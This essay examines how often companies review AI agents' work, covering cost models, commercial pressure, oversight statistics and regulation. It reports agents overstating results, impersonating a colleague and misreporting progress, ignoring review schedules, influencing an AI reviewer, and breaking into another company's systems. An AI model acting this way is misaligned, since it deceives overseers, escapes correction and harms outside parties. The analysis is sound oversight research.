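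Tests can have the same blind spots. According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), tests written by language models tend to reflect the writing model's own errors, whereas people's errors vary more widely. A good alternative for the migration is for engineers to run the old and new applications on the same inputs and compare the results. This comparison needs no model's judgement and catches misreadings that every model would share, but it can't catch an action that leaves the results unchanged, such as copying the customer records elsewhere.

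An agent may also learn to influence an AI reviewer, as the loan agent did with a frozen copy of its own model. A person or an unrelated model would probably be harder to influence.

### Reading the summary instead of the work

Reviewers can also read the agent's account of its work instead of the work itself. If this cut reading and testing from six minutes per hour of agent work to one, the migration would take about 16 hours of reviewer time instead of 29.5. The fixed time would remain, and the reviewer would depend on the agent to report its own mistakes.

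Agents are not reliable enough for reviewers to read only their summaries. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing, yet their write-ups overstated the results. Claims about a migration are easier to check than claims about open-ended research, because a reviewer can ask for the test results, but a reviewer who reads only the summary doesn't check them.

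An agent can also mislead its reader without overstating anything on purpose. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nobody could have discovered the problem from those reports. In 72% of the 95 failed runs they studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent that has overlooked such evidence is unlikely to include it in a summary.

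In a safer summary, software would list the files changed, the commands run and the tests passed, and the agent would explain only its reasons. The reviewer could use the summary to decide which parts of the work to inspect. Caveats in the agent's explanation also deserve attention. The research agents that ignored their review schedule responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings, and they persisted with unpromising ideas.

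### Reviewing the plan before work starts

Reviewing the plan can reduce the number of errors that reviewers have to find later, but it doesn't replace any later review. Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour on the migration plan, at a cost of $75, and this prevents a third of the spoiling errors. With reviews every three hours, expected rework falls from $2,000 to about $1,330. The plan review would pay for itself even if it prevented only one error in 25.

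A third seems possible but optimistic, judging by the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. In 37 of them, the original fault arose while agents were setting the scope of the job or deciding what to do. Agents also make such decisions mid-job, so a review of the opening plan could have caught fewer than 37.

In a survey by Newman and colleagues, more developers agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss designs with them less in advance, partly because AI makes it so quick to test an idea by building it. One engineering manager responded by asking the team to write a plan explaining the design and the reasons for it, and to keep it with the code. In a chain, such a plan would also give every later agent and reviewer the same explanation of the job's purpose.

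A good plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so someone still has to compare the work with the plan. An agent that intends to do harm will also leave the harmful steps out of its plan.

### Which to try first

Plan review is the best place to start, because it takes little effort and removes no other check. The company should then add tests that don't depend on the agent's judgement and an AI reviewer built on a different, equally capable model. If people are still overloaded, it can sort the work by risk, fully review anything serious or irreversible, and sample the rest. It should add summaries last, and reviewers should use them only to decide what to read.

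Suppose 14 of the migration's 54 handoffs involve the tests, the database layout, access rights, payments, the transfer of customer records or final acceptance.

| Work | What people review | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | All of it | 30 minutes |
| 14 high-risk handoffs | All 14 | 7.7 hours |
| 40 routine handoffs | 4 chosen at random | 2.2 hours |
| Total | | 10.4 hours |

This is about a third of the original 29.5 hours, so one reviewer could check the work of 15 agents working at a person's pace. Each routine batch adds another 33 minutes if the tests or the AI reviewer flag it for a person to check, or if the agent flags it because it is unsure.

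The four random reviews also test whether the routine work is as safe as the company believes, but slowly. If one routine batch in ten contained a spoiling error, reviewers who caught every error they saw would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 29 reviews. At four per migration, 29 reviews take more than seven migrations. A company starting its first migration should sample more than a tenth of the routine batches, or run fewer agents until it knows how safe the routine work is.

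## Why commercial use moves towards longer episodes and lighter reviews

The AI companies themselves are running more agents. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the same time, as 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. Son Luong Ngoc, quoted in LeadDev, believes most AI labs now want ten engineers to supervise 1,000 coding agents. If those agents worked at a person's pace, each engineer would have 36 seconds for each hour of an agent's work.

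The time between reviews grows for two reasons. Agents make fewer errors, so even a careful company can leave them alone for longer. Companies also face commercial pressure to review less, whether or not their agents have improved.

### Better agents and commercial pressure

In about a year, METR's estimates of the 50% horizon rose from around five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to around a working week. For a company that places no value on a short horizon, the square-root rule then lengthens the best interval from 3 hours to 8.5. The longer batches would average 0.15 spoiling errors each, down from 0.42. A company can therefore tell the two causes apart by counting the errors per batch. If its long batches contain as many as its short ones used to, it has lengthened the interval faster than its agent has improved.

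Commercial pressure comes partly from wages, since computing gets cheaper while reviewers' time generally doesn't. Teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) said that the cost of running an agent was negligible compared with the cost of experts such as doctors and senior engineers. As agent time gets cheaper, so does rework, which lengthens the best interval between reviews even if the agent makes just as many errors.

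Heavy users are an exception. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. A reviewer at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. Where agents cost more than reviewers, redoing work is expensive, so a company saves money by catching errors early.

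Delay also pushes companies to review less often. If a stopped agent waits 2.2 hours for a reviewer, the average in the earlier queue at 80% utilisation, and each hour of delay costs the company $20 in lost business, every review costs $44 more and the best interval rises from 3 hours to 4.4. Some work is less urgent. Pan and colleagues found that 66% of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and some of the teams they interviewed ran their agents overnight. Such a team loses little if a reviewer opens the work in the morning.

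The third source of pressure is that much of the benefit of short, closely watched episodes goes to people outside the company running the agents. METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no say in how closely OpenAI supervised those agents. A company that counts only its own costs will leave such harm out of the safety price *s*.

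The next table shows how much this matters. It assumes that shortening the time between reviews by one hour is worth $12.50 per hour of agent work to everyone affected, and varies the company's share of that benefit.

| Agent's 50% horizon | Best interval if the company gets all the benefit | If it gets a fifth | If it gets none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 20 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours | 6.0 hours |
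| 40 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.5 hours | 8.5 hours |

A company that ignores harm to others reviews half as often as it should when its agents have a five-hour horizon, and a fifth as often when they have a 40-hour horizon, so the problem gets worse as agents improve. At 40 hours, a company that did count that harm would pay for five times as many reviews as a rival that didn't, which is the kind of disadvantage Carlsmith fears for short-horizon training.

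### How long people leave agents alone

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied millions of interactions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and with other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. The study timed each Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months.

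Only the very longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so the later figures include many more beginners. Anthropic also suspects that people went from holiday projects back to more limited tasks at work.

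Turn length rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. It suggests that users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work. Turn length is a rough measure of supervision, though. A user may watch a 45-minute turn from start to finish, and a faster model shortens a turn without anyone checking more of the work.

Experienced users also approved fewer actions in advance. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and interrupting. Some may simply have taken a while to change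 the settings, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

Among the other companies' agents, people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Anthropic's explanation for this unexpected drop is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work. Under the first explanation, people review less because they lack the time, whether or not the agent is good enough to work alone.

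At Anthropic, the evidence points more towards better agents. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

According to a later Anthropic report covering about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool. Anyone who approved every action would spend half the working week on approvals.

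OpenAI's figures are more recent and concern longer tasks. Its researchers' agents became more successful between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Someone who steps in once during a task has not necessarily reviewed it, and the figure does not show how many unsuccessful tasks needed help.

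By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. If those agents worked at a person's pace and someone reviewed them every three hours, as in the staffing example, reviews would take up about 57% of each person's day. That would leave less than half the day for research, so the researchers presumably review less often or less thoroughly.

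Anthropic has moved much of its monitoring to software. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic published in September. A real-time monitor checked more than a billion decisions by agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Other software examined completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. People received the 50 or so most serious, or about one in 2,000. This monitoring looks for dangerous behavior and is done in addition to code review, so people read more than these 50 transcripts.

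### Reviewing ten times as many changes

The growth in output shows why AI companies turn to software for review. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. However, *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a chart showing a peak of 30,401 on September 9 and a usual level of about 17,000 in early September. Anthropic also introduced a new code review system over the summer. If engineers divide their work into smaller changes under that system, part of the increase comes from counting the same amount of work as more changes.

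Even so, no company could staff conventional reviews for this many changes. At 15 minutes per change before anyone reads a line, the fixed time alone would occupy about 80 people full time for the changes merged in May, about 530 at the early September level, and 950 at the peak.

Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for one team at Anthropic. Before a person looks at a change, AI agents check it for bugs and security problems. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, although changes to some files always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author.

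From June to September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to undo fell by more than 40%. The reduction in human review looks justified if judged by errors per batch. But the fall in that share may be due more to the AI reviewers than to better code, and the total damage may not have fallen. If merges exactly doubled and the share undone fell by exactly 40%, the team undid 20% more changes than before. The team has also made errors less harmful by releasing changes gradually and undoing them quickly, which is a good reason to review less wherever an error can be undone.

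The team says it aims for the least human review time that doesn't raise the rate of incidents or of changes it has to undo. That target accounts for review time and for errors that someone notices, much as the square-root rule does when *s* is zero. An agent that spent ten hours working towards something harmful without causing an incident would affect neither measure.

Human reviews at Anthropic seem to have been light even before AI review was introduced. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Only 16% of changes received substantive comments, compared with 54% once AI reviewers read nearly every change. Anthropic's customers reported a similar bottleneck, with many changes skimmed rather than read thoroughly. AI review may therefore be better than the reviews people were actually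 doing, even if it is no better than the thorough reviews they were supposed to do.

Results from other companies are more worrying. Osmani cites further results from the Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which the ratio of incidents to pull requests rose by 242.7% as teams went from low to high AI use. One would expect the opposite if better agents had made review less necessary. The comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at those companies, and Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in bug reports per developer in their study.

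Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* argues for letting software approve changes, citing the software company Intercom. More than 19% of Intercom's changes go through with no human reviewer, and the company undid 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code, compared with 5.39% of those that people wrote. If developers give agents the easier changes, that gap is weak evidence about which writes better code. Rewind also reports that all of Intercom's past outages came from changes a person had approved. That would be expected if people used to approve nearly everything, so although it shows that human review misses errors, it isn't evidence that software would have missed fewer.

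### Work in which people still step in often

Most companies don't work like AI labs. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and based their main results on 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot. In 68% of those systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The survey shows that long unsupervised runs were unusual among working systems only a year ago. It is not a reliable estimate of how agents run today, because it dates from July to October 2025 and recruited partly through the researchers' own networks.

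Pan and colleagues found that teams kept runs short to make their agents reliable, deliberately giving up some of what the agents could do. When asked why they had built agents, 72% of respondents mentioned reducing the hours people spend on tasks, and only 12% mentioned reducing risk. A team that keeps its agent to ten steps because the agent breaks down after fifteen will allow more steps once a better model arrives. The short runs are evidence that agents were unreliable in 2025, and give little reason to expect that companies will keep runs short.

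Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). The company's progress may depend on AI more than that figure indicates. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI systems that help build their successors a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

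The 88% figure is also compatible with light review. A person who writes two sentences of instructions and never opens the finished code has still steered the change. The Claude Code team could reach its goal of one person per change, with the author as that person, and still report human involvement in nearly all changes.

*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study from banking software, measures human involvement more directly. People had to steer, correct or guide the agents an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of two, and each request took an average of 7.8 rounds of work by agents and people. The two products in the study needed similar numbers of interventions per request (3.0 and 2.6), but the one with fewer interventions needed more rounds. The agents evidently completed some of the extra rounds without help, so the time between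 human checks can grow without the company deciding to lengthen it.

### Whether it is enough to be able to intervene

Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent without approving each action, provided they can step in when it matters. On this view, the fall in approvals is not alarming, because experienced users interrupt more. Claude Code also limits itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic therefore opposes rules requiring approval for every action, which it thinks would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

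The interruptions are weaker support for this than they seem. Only 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they supplied context or corrections in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, dispute the assumption that a person who rarely takes part can step in when it matters. They draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents likewise lose the skill to judge the work and lose track of what is going on, and that some never acquire the skill.

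In research on coding agents, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. Someone who has to intervene in the fortieth hour of a migration would first have to build a mental model of the code.

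*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people who used chatbots to write essays. It does not establish how quickly a reviewer's skill declines or at what review interval the decline begins. But such a decline would change how the interval should be calculated. If lengthening the interval from 3 hours to 8.5 lowers the chance that each review catches an error from 100% to 70%, the agent builds an average of 7.9 hours of work on each error, instead of the 4.3 hours assumed in the square-root rule. Redoing the extra work would use up part of what the company saved on reviews.

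Like Turan, Mitchell and colleagues expect people who have to approve every action to stop paying attention. They recommend adding friction at important moments, training people to recognise fatigue, rotating overseers and making sure people keep practising the work itself. Rotation adds to the fixed time each review takes, because someone new to a job needs longer to work out what it is for, and this matters more when reviews are frequent. A review every few hours, with enough time to understand the work, avoids both constant requests and long gaps in oversight, but companies have the most reason to cut this kind of review.

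Suppliers are making it easier to intervene during a long run. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* promotes a coding agent that users can correct partway through without losing its progress. Each correction wastes less work, so a company could use this feature to check more often. The feature also removes a practical reason to end an episode, which makes it more likely that one agent will do the whole task and keep its memory throughout.

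### What could make companies review more

**Liability** would affect the calculation most directly, because a company that has to pay for harm to others has a reason to include it in *s*. In the table above, with a 40-hour horizon, making a company pay even a fifth of that cost shortens its best interval from 8.5 hours to 3.5. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

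The lawsuit is too recent to have changed how anyone staffs reviews. It concerns a developer testing its own models, so a company that deploys someone else's agent can't infer much from it about who would pay if the agent damaged a customer's systems. The incident had already disrupted OpenAI's own work before the lawsuit, as the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tightened its controls.

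Outside audits have so far depended on companies' consent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they monitored their agents. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These audits can reveal how a lab supervises its agents, but they don't cover the thousands of companies that only use the agents.

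Ordinary companies already have audits that require one person to check another's work, especially where money is involved. Meta's automated review system, for instance, leaves people to review code that is subject to financial controls. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns that GitHub, where many teams review code, can count a bot's approval towards the number a change needs, so a change could pass without the required human check. It recommends requiring approval from named owners of the code, who must be people, and keeping their passwords and other credentials away from agents. Even then, an auditor can see that someone approved a change but not whether they read it. A company under pressure could keep every checkpoint and save time by reading less at each.

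**Legal duties of human oversight** have the same weakness. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, avoid relying on the system too much, and override it. This is closer to Anthropic's idea of being able to intervene than to a rule that someone must approve every action. Mitchell and colleagues object that frameworks of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically do these things at each decision. An overseer with 36 seconds for every hour of work could not do them, whatever powers the law granted. The Act's effect on review intervals is hard to see so far, and a migration of ordinary business software would probably not count as high-risk.

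Rules that cover only some uses can also move work elsewhere. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the computing it allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the fall. The restriction still had a purpose, since it concerned the dangers of one model. A legal duty to review agents' work closely in one department might similarly lead a company to use its agents in another.

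Customers can already pay for more review by software. Anthropic, for example, sells its AI code reviewer as a more thorough and more expensive option than its earlier tool. But this doesn't shorten the time between human checks. Customers who want human review would have trouble verifying it, because an application looks much the same whether someone reviewed it every three hours or only at the end. They would have to specify the checkpoint interval and the share of handoffs that a person reads in full in the contract, and ask for the results of tests with planted errors.
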